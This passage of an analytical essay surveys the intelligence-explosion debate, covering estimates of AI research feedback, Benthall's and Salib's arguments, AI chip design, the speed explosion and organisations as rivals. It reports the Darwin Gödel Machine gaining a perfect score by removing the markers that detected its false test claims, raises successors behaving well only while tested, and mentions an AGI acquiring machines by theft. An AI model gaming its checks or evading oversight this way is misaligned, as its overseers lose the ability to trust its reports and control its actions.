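The uncertainty is large. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought raises its best guess for AI software to between 1 and 4, because the historical figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing rapidly and may have needed that growth to run their experiments. The final range includes the threshold and rests more on judgment than measurement, so it supports taking an explosion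 seriously but not expecting one.

If the first doubling takes a month, then even in the slow case, where *r* is 0.7, software becomes about 32 times as capable in 300 days and improves more slowly after that. If *r* is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days, and capability in the model becomes infinite in less than three months. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall at some point. Forethought expects it to reach zero at the physical limits of what the hardware can do, but sees no reason why those limits should be just above the capability of the first AI that can automate its own research.

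Training also takes time, often months for a leading model. Forethought replies that AI systems could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, they could make the next training run ten times larger and finish it in a third of the time. Each cycle might then be shorter than the last, but the new model would be less capable than if the whole gain had gone into a larger training run.

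### Harder ideas and slow steps

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind could last long enough to matter. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that several ordinary processes work against such growth. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In most areas, whichever step is hardest to improve may also hold up progress, and every process eventually meets physical limits.

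The chip figure shows that research becomes harder, but an explosion requires only that researchers multiply faster than the difficulty does. Forethought reports that over the history of computer hardware, the cost of computing has halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, although it thinks this may be somewhat too high. By this measure, *r* was still far above 1 even as ideas in the chip industry became much harder to find. Thorstad's point about physical limits is harder to dispute, since everyone agrees that *r* must eventually fall, though they disagree about when.

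His objection about slow steps may be the most serious. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, explain it with a system that needs two processes, whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here *A* is the efficiency of the whole, and *A₁* and *A₂* are the efficiencies of the two processes. If the processes use equal resources and AI can improve only one of them, even cutting that one's use to zero would at most double the efficiency of the whole. Cunningham and eight other economists expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and progress then stalls on the rest. AlphaEvolve's speed-up of one piece of Gemini's training code is the kind of gain they mean. Code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can also get at most twice as fast.

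Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* reaches a similar conclusion from how AI companies work. It predicts that models will become central to developing new ones, but that adding agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. Evidence on repeated attempts supports this, since copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems.

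A participant in the LessWrong exchange objected that for many of the problems AI has to solve, the time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem, even with the best possible algorithm. Once a system has found that algorithm, it can't improve on it. This is true, but an AGI rarely needs the perfect answer to the hardest version of a problem, and good approximate methods are often fast. The history of algorithms gives the objection some support. An analysis that Forethought cites found that, for large amounts of data, close to half of all classes of algorithms had hardly improved over several decades. About a quarter had doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter had doubled more than once a year.

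### Benthall's argument about prediction

Benthall's 2017 paper gives a more fundamental reason why rewriting software might not help much. Bostrom had proposed that the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, his word for how strongly a system resists improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

If a system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall points out that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, because the system makes the easy discoveries first. Suppose effort equals intelligence, *I*, which starts at 1. With recalcitrance fixed at 1, intelligence reaches 148 after five units of time. With recalcitrance equal to 1 + *I*, it reaches only 4.5, and from then on it grows by a nearly constant amount per unit of time.

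To find out which case is more realistic, Benthall looks at prediction, on the grounds that getting better at almost anything involves predicting it better. He models a mind that follows Bayes' rule. It starts with a *prior*, meaning how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and updates these probabilities as data come in. Such a mind could improve its predictions in four ways:

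- It could calculate its updates more accurately, but not more accurately than perfectly.
- It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior. Benthall thinks it can't do this intelligently, because the prior is by definition whatever the mind believes independently of the data.
- It could get better data, but only by interacting with the world.

He concludes that a system can't get far by changing its algorithms alone, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who controls data and hardware.

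The argument is sound, but the limits it sets on accuracy and speed may be very high. Perfect Bayesian updating over a rich set of hypotheses would take more computing power than anyone will ever have, so every real system uses approximations, which can improve enormously. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. This reduction came from better algorithms rather than better hardware. Knowing that a limit exists is therefore of little use to an AGI's opponents unless they also know how high it is.

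The claim about priors depends on what counts as learning from data. Engineers often try several network designs and keep the one that learns best, which changes the assumptions built into the network before it is trained on new data. Benthall could call this learning from data, and he would be right in a formal sense. But an AGI could do the same experiments with data it already had. It could also produce some kinds of data on its own computer, by running programs or checking proofs.

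Benthall's strongest point is that an AGI cannot get new data about the outside world by modifying itself. To learn what a foreign minister said in private this morning, or how a new drug affects people after ten years, it would have to ask, look, spy or wait. This limits what an AGI could achieve by thinking alone, more so in politics and medicine than in mathematics or programming. The limit matters much less if the AGI has access to the internet and to laboratories, which Benthall's conclusion leaves open. He says the recalcitrance of gathering data depends on the environment.

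### How strong the feedback is now

In the 2010s this debate had to rely on hypothetical machines. AI companies now use their own models for a large part of their research, so researchers can begin to measure the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues write the condition for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in hardware or human labour as a product of three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI capability) > 1

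They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort spent on improving them have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. A 1 per cent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points, so each additional point must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent for the product to exceed 1. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that the real figure has been about 9 per cent since programming agents came into use.

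On these numbers the product is about 0.6. Each improvement leads to further improvements worth about 0.6 of the first, and the total stops at about 2.4 times the original gain. This is useful to an AI company but well short of an explosion. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from his premise, because a machine that can design better machines may still gain less from each round of improvement than from the one before.

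The estimate depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Published figures for the yearly improvement in algorithms differ widely, and one that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold a year across all the methods AI companies use. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below their estimate of the real effect. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal programming work had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than the calculation assumes, each unit of effort is producing less, which would raise the threshold.

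The evidence on productivity is also weak, because most of it is self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four times. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, and engineers may overestimate their own speedup. Still, all these figures have been rising, and Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's note calls the calculation "very loose" and says there is no overwhelming evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks.

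A more direct measure would be the share of technical advances that AI systems produce. Cunningham and colleagues count this among the biggest unknowns and would like AI companies to publish it. AI systems could produce a large share of advances and still speed up progress only slightly if the remaining steps, such as choosing what to study or waiting for experiments to finish, limit how fast research can go.

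Today's measurements are also little help in predicting what would happen after full automation, the case Forethought studies. People and AI systems currently share the work, so a better model speeds up only part of it. If AI did all of it, the middle term in the product could become much larger. Progress might also accelerate only in a narrow sense. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broader ones that affect the economy, and show that the first could improve rapidly without the second. An AGI in that position would be excellent at making training code efficient but might be no better than before at running a company or winning a war.

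### Whether an improved AI would keep its goals

An AI that can improve itself also has to consider whether to do so. Benthall repeats Bostrom's list of aims that agents with very different goals would share, which includes "cognitive enhancement" and "goal-content integrity", meaning keeping one's present goals. Bostrom's reason for the second is that an agent that wants to cure malaria, for example, will expect fewer cures if its future self no longer wants them. An agent that rewrites its own software can advance one of these aims at the expense of the other.

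The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI faces the same problem as people do, which is not knowing how to make sure the new AI shares its goals. If it understands the danger and hasn't solved the problem, it has a reason to hold back. An AI might therefore decide against starting an intelligence explosion even if it could.

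How much the argument applies depends on what the AI changes. If its goals are a product of its weights, adding a calculator or a better file editor won't change those goals. Retraining the weights could, much as SEAL lost earlier knowledge when it updated its weights. A successor trained from scratch would have whatever goals its training happened to produce. The largest gains in ability probably come from new successors, so an AI would have the most reason to fear the changes that would improve its abilities most.

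Changes to the surrounding code carry some risk too. Researchers once set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a common fault, in which the agent falsely claimed to have run tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false claims, without fixing the fault. An AI that judged its own modifications by a test score could be misled in the same way.

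An AI would have some advantages over human researchers in dealing with this. It could put a copy of itself and a candidate successor into thousands of identical situations and compare what they did. It could also make many small changes, checking each one, instead of one large change. But the tests would cover only the situations it thought of, and a successor able to recognise a test might behave well only while being tested. The AI would also need to know what its own goals were, and current models have poor access to their own workings.

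Salib's argument could fail in several ways. An AI may not care whether its goals survive, especially if its training rewarded it for finishing the task at hand. It may care but misjudge the risk, as many people do. It may also expect a rival to go ahead anyway. Conitzer describes companies and countries in this position, each of which might prefer that nobody start the process but would rather start it than let another do so first. He adds that some people at the conference rejected this framing. An AI with competitors could reason as a company does.

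AI companies may also make the decision themselves. Researchers started the Darwin Gödel Machine, SEAL and AlphaEvolve without needing the model's consent. Some safety researchers hope to use AI systems to keep each successor's goals in line with human interests. Conitzer thinks it sensible to use AI's help but doubts that people can hand over the task completely, because they would first have to build the AI that takes it over, and build it correctly. An AI's hesitation would not protect people much either if companies simply used another system that did not object.

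## Changing one's own hardware

Forethought assumed a fixed amount of hardware when it estimated how fast AI software might improve. An AGI that could also improve its hardware might get past the limits of the chips it started on. Benthall doubted that an AGI could directly change its own hardware. Novalis replied that an AGI with a reconfigurable chip could, but thought this mattered little.

They may have been thinking of different things, because an AI could "modify its hardware" in four ways:

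- *Reconfiguring a programmable chip*, so that the same piece of silicon works as a different circuit.
- *Moving to more or faster machines* that already exist.
- *Designing a new chip*, which produces only a computer file.
- *Manufacturing the chip* and installing it in a data centre.

An AI with the right permissions can reconfigure a chip in less than a minute and start running on other machines within minutes. AI systems can design fairly simple chips in a few days with little human help. But manufacturing an advanced chip takes months, and no AI can do it without a factory and the people who run it.

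### A circuit that evolved on a chip

The circuits of an ordinary chip are permanent after manufacture. A *field-programmable gate array*, or FPGA, is a grid of small cells that can each perform various simple logical operations on signals from their neighbours. Memory on the chip holds settings that determine what each cell does and how it connects to the others. Writing new settings into this memory creates a new circuit.

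*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) described the first circuit to evolve directly on an FPGA. Thompson used 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, all in one corner. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson didn't provide one. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, so the cells had to tell apart periods roughly 100,000 times longer than that, which many people thought was impossible.

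The settings for the 100 cells formed a string of 1,800 bits. Thompson's computer started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one into the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It kept the best string and made 49 new ones by recombining the more successful strings and flipping a few bits at random. After about 4,100 generations, the output switched cleanly between 5 and 0 volts. The experiment took two to three weeks, while Thompson worked on something else.

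Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic interference. Engineers normally avoid such effects because they can't calculate them, but the evolutionary search only had to measure whether the circuit worked.

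As a result, the circuit did not transfer well. When Thompson loaded the best string into a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another string in the final population did almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations, or about seven hours of testing, restored perfect performance. The circuit also made errors when the chip was much warmer or cooler than during the experiment. Thompson expected it to fail on a second chip of the same model, since no two chips are exactly alike, but he did not test this in the 1996 paper.

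An AGI that improved itself this way would face a trade-off between efficiency and portability. Copying a mind or restoring its saved state works because digital chips of one type give practically the same results despite small physical differences. A mind that relied on the peculiarities of one chip could get more out of it, but a copy on another chip might not work. Thompson proposed testing each circuit on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. This should make the circuits more portable, but it would also rule out some of the tricks that had made the original circuit so small.

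Reconfiguring an FPGA is quick. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) used an FPGA to test processors that language models had designed. Loading a finished circuit and running an 11-second test took 27.5 seconds. Turning a new design into FPGA settings and testing it took 24.5 minutes, so an AI could try nearly 60 designs a day on one board.

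Programmable circuits are, however, slower than permanent ones. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI system that designed an encryption circuit for both an FPGA and a permanent chip. The FPGA version ran at about 1 GHz. According to the design software, the permanent version would run at 3.2 GHz and encrypt about four times as much data per second. An AGI would therefore gain from an FPGA only if a circuit made for its own work saved more time than the slower hardware added. Today's leading models run mostly on permanent chips, whose circuits they can't reconfigure.

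### More machines and faster machines

Moving to better machines would usually help an AGI much more. A digital mind consists of numbers and instructions, so it can run on any computer that has enough memory and can carry out the same operations. A brain stores what it has learned in the connections between its cells. Nobody can read all of those connections out, and there is no faster brain to put them into. This is why Sotala counts any hardware beyond the equivalent of a human brain as an advantage for the digital mind.

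Copying the files takes seconds, and cloud companies rent out machines within minutes to anyone with an account and the money. An AI agent with both can do this today without asking a person each time.

A faster processor can shorten work that extra processors can't. Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 90 of those hours are work that many processors can share. Adding processors never shortens the other ten hours. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to extra copies of a mind. A processor that is twice as fast halves those ten hours too.

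Sotala also cites a reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who observed that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems. The part of the work that processors can share then grows, while the sequential part stays about the same. In the example, 100 processors running for the full 100 hours could do 100 times as much of the shareable work. An AGI that rented 100 times as many machines might not answer a question much sooner, but it could consider far more possibilities before answering.

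In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) went further, arguing that a machine with *n* times the processing power would do much more than *n* times as much science. He reasoned that two scientists who communicate well achieve more than two who work separately, even though they can exchange only words, and that the parts of one large machine could share everything they know in full detail. He offered this as an afterthought, without evidence. Current networks only partly support this claim, because separately trained parts often can't use each other's internal numbers.

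### Adding hardware to a brain

People can't move to a better brain, but surgeons can add electronics to the one they have. Sotala cites research into artificial replacements for the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. He and a colleague imagined "exocortices", implants that would gradually take over the work of the brain's outer layer.

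Brain implants in 2026 are far from that. The best-known company, Neuralink, first implanted its device in a person in January 2024, and about 20 people had one by early 2026. Its 1,024 electrodes pick up signals in a brain with some 86 billion neurons, which lets people with paralysis control a computer by intending to move. This greatly helps someone who can't use their hands, but a healthy person can do the same things with a mouse and no surgery.

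Memory implants come closer to improving thought itself. Hampson and colleagues (2018) worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They recorded the patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful memories, then reproduced those patterns with electrical stimulation, and the patients' recall improved by about a third. The trial was small, and many of the patients already had poor memory. No implant has yet been shown to improve a healthy person's reasoning, and replacing an implant with a better one requires another operation.

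### Designing a chip

To design a chip, engineers first choose its *architecture*, meaning its main parts and how they work together. They then write code that describes what each part does at every tick of the clock, test it extensively, and work out where every component and wire will go. Sending the finished layout to a factory is called *tape-out*.

AI first became useful in the later stages of chip design. Google's AlphaChip mainly does floorplanning, the arrangement of a chip's large blocks. In 2021 its developers reported in *Nature* that it could do this in under six hours, with results at least as good as those of human engineers. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method and found that simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, generally did better. Google's researchers replied that this test had left out AlphaChip's initial training on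 earlier chips and had used far less computing power.

Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that by 2024 Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips. That shows the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but a fair comparison would require testing both methods on the same commercial designs, which companies rarely share. AlphaEvolve's contribution to Google's hardware was also narrow. It simplified one arithmetic circuit.

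OpenAI's Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, is the strongest example so far of AI helping to make a physical chip. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that its models had helped take the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*, this usually takes two to three years for a high-performance chip. Tom's Hardware reports that AI-assisted design improved one multiplier circuit by 56 per cent over human versions, but reduced the area of two larger computing units by only 10 and 8 per cent. People still chose the architecture. Nobody has published how long the same team would have taken without AI, and OpenAI's partner, Broadcom, has long experience of making chips.

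Other systems do much more of the design themselves. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that took a 219-word specification and produced the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. The processor was expected to perform about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. The agent made some odd mistakes. For example, it once reasoned that using fewer dependent lines of code would shorten the slowest path through the circuit, as if the code were a program run line by line. The researchers concluded that experienced architects would still need to guide such systems.

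Their newer version, from May 2026, worked for 80 hours on an accelerator for language models. It started from a short description and a published algorithm and chose the architecture itself. Krishna and colleagues say the new system can handle tasks 80 times larger than the old one could. But they had too few servers to test the accelerator on contexts longer than 64 tokens, and real conversations can run to many thousands. This kind of work no longer requires a chip company. Hsu, an unaffiliated researcher, took a similar small processor to a finished layout using an AI agent on a single workstation and a consumer subscription.

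Short tests can mislead. In one of Itoh and Kadomoto's experiments, a change to a processor made it faster over 10 rounds of a standard test but 9.98 per cent slower over 8,000. The fault appeared only at round 238, when part of the processor got stuck in a state that made it wait unnecessarily. The slowdown showed up on the FPGA more than three hours before it did in a full simulation, and the AI agents then traced the cause and fixed it. People set the goals and approved the work throughout.

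*AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, November 2026) reports on Frostbite, a processor whose makers say AI agents invented its architecture. In simulations before manufacture, it had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor that carries out instructions strictly in order. The ratio fell to 3.83 on the 15 tasks that AI had not tuned. If the claim is right, AI has begun to do the part of the work that OpenAI left to people. However, the comparison is with a basic type of processor, and a real chip may not match its simulation.

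### From a finished design to a working chip

A factory builds a chip in layers, using a set of patterned plates called masks. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a set for the most advanced chips at over $30 million. A design mistake can mean paying for new masks and waiting for another batch, so engineers often spend more than half of a chip's budget on checking the design beforehand.

An advanced chip usually spends about three months or more in the factory. Jalapeño, an unusually fast project, would take about a year and a half in total on its planned schedule: nine months of design, three in the factory and six from samples to deployment. Avcıoğlu (2026), in *OpenAI launches first in-house AI chip in partnership with Broadcom*, reported in June that samples were running in the laboratory and that the companies planned the first deployment by the end of the year. HotHardware gives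 2028 as the reported date for the next version.

An AGI acting through a company could pay another company's factory to make its chips, as Nvidia and many other chip companies do. It would then depend on the factory's staff and suppliers, and on a government that could stop the shipment.

New chips also need memory and electricity, and both are scarce. Better design can ease the memory shortage, which Krishna and colleagues noted in May 2026. Their accelerator compresses the key-value cache by a factor of 4.3, so the 33 gigabytes that Llama 3.1 70B needs for 100,000 tokens would shrink to about 8. Electricity is harder to save at this scale. OpenAI plans to deploy Jalapeño in data centres that use gigawatts of power, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In the busiest American data-centre regions, a new site can wait years for a grid connection.

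### The speed explosion

These delays matter for an old argument that hardware could improve almost without limit. If AIs design processors, faster processors make the AIs think faster, so they finish the next design sooner. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this the "speed explosion" and traces it to Solomonoff. It is independent of an intelligence explosion, since a mind can become faster without becoming more intelligent.

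Solomonoff wrote the idea as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx  and  d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here *c* is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on machine researchers, so the first equation means that the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. The second means that the price of computing falls faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff chose *A* so that the original community would double *x* every four years. If each year's spending could at first buy machines equal to a tenth of the human community, *c* becomes infinite after about 11 years. He took this as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but still expected the community to grow at least 100-fold in that time.

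Chalmers quotes a simpler version by Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles each time the researchers experience two years of work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would eventually end the process, but sees little reason to think human brains are near them.

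Neither version accounts for manufacturing. Jalapeño's schedule implies that making, testing and installing each new chip takes roughly nine months. If it takes nine months however fast the chip's designers think, the times change as follows.

| Doubling of speed | Design only | Design and manufacture |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 33 months |
| Second | 12 months | 21 months |
| Third | 6 months | 15 months |
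| Fourth | 3 months | 12 months |
| Fifth | 1.5 months | 10.5 months |

By the end of the fourth year, the AIs have doubled their speed once instead of infinitely many times. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but none takes less than nine months. Amdahl's law applies here too, because faster thinking can't shorten manufacturing.

The process would still produce eight doublings in ten years, making the AIs 256 times faster. AIs might also shorten the nine months by improving factories and testing, although chemical processes and construction would still take time. But it is generous to assume that every new chip would double the speed. Sotala pointed out that recent gains in computing had come increasingly from doing more things at once, which speeds up a mind only to the extent that its work can be split into parts that run simultaneously.

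Hutter's *Can intelligence explode* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, separates speed from intelligence and compares what fast minds and ordinary human observers would experience. Their experiences differ greatly when a fast mind has to wait for something physical. To a mind that thinks 100 times faster than a person, waiting three months for a factory would feel like waiting 25 years.

### Whether hardware is a minor point

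Benthall's premise that an AGI can't directly change its hardware is false for programmable chips, and he overlooks how easily software can move to better machines. The premise does hold for manufacturing, the source of most lasting hardware improvements. He used it to deny that an AGI would have an *immediate* advantage, and the delays in making chips support that conclusion.

Novalis was right that a reconfigurable chip adds little, since most AI models don't run on one and it would probably slow them down. But hardware as a whole matters, because it determines how fast an AGI thinks and how many copies of it can run. An AGI that gained access to ten times as many existing machines would benefit within the hour, whereas designing and obtaining a better chip would take more than a year. It would get that access through money, permission or theft, not by redesigning itself.

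## Whether organisations already have these abilities

Companies can also buy more computing power without altering their employees' brains. Benthall thought organisations could already do much of what an AGI was supposed to do better than people.

### Benthall's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. An organisation includes its computers as well as its people.
2. It pursues goals, and often achieves them better than any single person could.
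3. It can replace its members and its software.
4. It can improve the tools with which it improves itself.

If all four are true, organisations are already self-improving intelligences with more than human ability, and they are the fair rivals to an AGI.

The first premise responds to Muehlhauser, who had told Benthall that skulls limit the size of the brains in an organisation, while an AI could fill a warehouse. Benthall replied that many organisations already have such a warehouse. CVS, an American pharmacy chain, uses a loyalty card to record what customers buy, then searches the data for patterns that help it stock shelves and set prices. No employee could do that in her head. A commenter objected that such a system is only as good as its algorithms, and that once those approach human level, the company has an AGI. That may be true, but Benthall needed only to claim that the company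 is already more capable than a person.

The second premise was harder to defend. Muehlhauser thought that organisations lacked versatility, since few are good at both digging oil wells and composing music. Benthall answered that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count. Another commenter noted that the chess computer Deep Blue would also pass that test, because chess is its only goal. Benthall's better answer was that an organisation can acquire skills it lacks, for example by hiring a good flute player if it needs one.

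Benthall's example for the fourth premise was Git, a program that tracks changes to software and that its developers use to develop Git itself. Novalis replied that people remained part of this process and that nobody planned to modify them. Benthall thought the organisation did modify them, because developers have to learn each new feature. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows that one improvement leads to others worth at least as much, which a runaway process would require.

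Sotala reports a similar view from Bach (2010), who argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual. Bach expected AGI to give them more power without changing their basic nature.

### Hanson's doubts about a sudden takeover

Hanson compares an AI with an even stronger rival, the whole world economy. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his description of a "local" intelligence explosion. In this scenario, a small team with very few resources discovers a powerful new design for AI and keeps it secret. Within days or months, its AI becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined, even though others, including other AIs, are also innovating and guarding against theft.

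Hanson lists 15 reasons to doubt this, several of which concern where progress comes from. He argues that brains, cities and economies work well because of many good details, and that their overall design matters less. He also argues that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses, and that humans overtook other primates mainly by sharing what they learned. If he is right, one AI working alone would struggle to get far ahead of a world of people and machines that learn from one another.

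The list is very compressed, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who thought the works Hanson cites support him less strongly than his wording suggests. Hanson also claimed that the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference. A year later, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, so at least one design has mattered a great deal. But OpenAI built its first GPT model on the published design about a year after that, so an invention as important as the local scenario requires gave no single team a lasting lead.

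### Records, hiring, audits and reorganisation

An organisation saves its state in records. A hospital's charts let a night nurse continue the treatment that a day nurse began, and a software company can restore last month's version of its program exactly. But if the company dismisses a team and regrets it, it can't restore the team exactly, because some members will have found other jobs, and those who return may have forgotten things or hold a grudge.

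Records, like a programmer's notes, also leave out whatever nobody thought to write down. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons had forgotten how to make a material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records of the process from the 1980s and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, engineers who recreated the process had trouble with the product because their ingredients lacked an impurity that had been essential in the original material. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

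*Hiring* lets an organisation add or swap skills in weeks or months, when learning them might take years, and it works for almost any skill that somebody on the job market has. But a new employee must still learn how the company works, and her colleagues must take time to teach her. Companies copy skills most easily when they can reduce a job to instructions. One commenter pointed out that the staff of a McDonald's probably couldn't work out from scratch how to run a restaurant, but can make a decent hamburger by following head office's procedures.

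Organisations inspect themselves through audits, accounts and performance reviews. They have an advantage over a neural network because their records are mostly in ordinary language, and nobody can read a file of weights the way a manager reads an old email. But people can hide things from an auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts year after year before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Even honest employees may misreport why they made a decision, as the shoppers did with the stockings.

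*Reorganisation* is the counterpart of self-modification. Managers can merge departments, change who reports to whom or pay people differently. One of Benthall's critics observed that this changes the people in an organisation and the connections between them, but not how any of those people think. Reorganisation is also hard to test. An AGI could try a thousand changes on a thousand copies of itself and keep only the best. A chain of shops can try a new procedure in a few branches first, but a company can't test whether merging its only two laboratories will help without merging them.

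Sotala accepts that organisations can do more work in parallel by adding people, and that practices such as peer review help them catch individual biases, although groups have biases of their own. Sotala also says that organisations can't design new mental modules, but this is true only if their computers don't count as part of the organisation. A bank that trains a neural network to detect fraud has added a specialised module that none of its employees' brains contain.

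### Company size and profit

Gwern, another member of the forum, replied to Benthall that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns. Gwern cited an analysis of more than 23,000 publicly traded companies by Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who found that profit per employee falls as companies grow. West blamed bureaucracy. Gwern concluded that companies either aren't very good at making profits or don't really aim to, and that either way they are a poor comparison for a powerful AI.

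This evidence is weaker than it looks. If profit were proportional to the number of employees raised to the power 0.9, a company that grew to ten times as many employees would make 10^0.9, or about 7.9, times as much profit. Profit per employee would fall by 21 per cent, but the company would be far richer, and a rival would have to contend with its total resources. Profit per employee also depends on the type of business. A supermarket chain needs many staff and an oil company relatively few, for reasons that have little to do with how intelligent either organisation is.

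Bettencourt and West found that output per person rises with size in cities, the opposite of the pattern in companies. Cities and companies are made up of the same kind of people, so the limits of human brains can't by themselves explain why large companies become less efficient. If the cause is the way companies organise people, a large group of AIs organised like a company might have the same problem. Benthall similarly replied that an AI could face diminishing returns.

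Gwern also noted that companies are short-lived, quoting an article that gave an average life of 40 to 50 years. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues found in *The mortality of companies* (2015) that half of publicly traded North American companies disappear from the market within about a decade, however old they already are. Often this is because another firm buys them. The buyer can keep whatever staff, patents and software it finds useful, so much of what the company had learned survives.

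### Conflicting interests

Employees have interests of their own, and Sotala uses the economist Mancur Olson's work to explain why this hampers large groups even when all members want the same thing. Suppose each of 100 employees can make an effort that takes 1 unit from her and brings the group 10 units, which everyone shares equally. She gets back only 0.1 units, so if she is selfish she won't make the effort. Yet if all 100 did, each would end up 9 units better off. In a group of five, she would get back 2 units and would have reason to contribute.

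Small groups can outmanoeuvre large ones, including inside an organisation. Sotala thinks the greatest weaknesses of organisations may be that they lose efficiency as they grow and that smaller interest groups can easily take over their goals.

Companies try to reduce the problem with bonuses, shares and supervision. Benthall thought some companies encouraged loyalty quite effectively, but gwern suspected that companies would work much better if they could make employees care only about the organisation.

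### How fast people communicate

Members of an organisation also have to tell one another what they know. One commenter estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits per second, compared with 10 million for the optic nerve, and called this a serious bottleneck.

Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour in general conveys only about 10 bits of information per second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can often guess what comes next, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, someone who speaks at 160 words a minute conveys about 13.

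The commenter's limit is several times higher than that, but estimates vary with the method. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) estimated about 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages. They considered only how well each syllable predicts the next. A listener who follows the whole conversation can predict more, and so learns less from each syllable.

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that the 10-bit estimate leaves out the unconscious work of controlling the body, which involves far more information. This is a good objection to the figure as a measure of what brains do. It matters less for organisations, because the unconscious processing that keeps an engineer balanced doesn't help her explain a bridge design to a colleague. The comparison with the optic nerve is also misleading, because it sets raw signals against the content of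 a message, and much of what the eye sends describes irrelevant surroundings, such as walls and furniture.

Adding people makes slow communication worse. A group of *n* people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. In a hierarchy, most of these pairs don't have to talk, but each manager must condense what a whole department knows into a short report.

Language models also communicate mainly in text, but much faster. A model that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four characters each, conveys about 400 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method. The difference in reading is even larger. A person would need about five hours to read 100,000 tokens of English, while a server that performs a quadrillion operations per second could process them with Llama 3.1 70B in about 14 seconds.

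### Whether copies would cooperate

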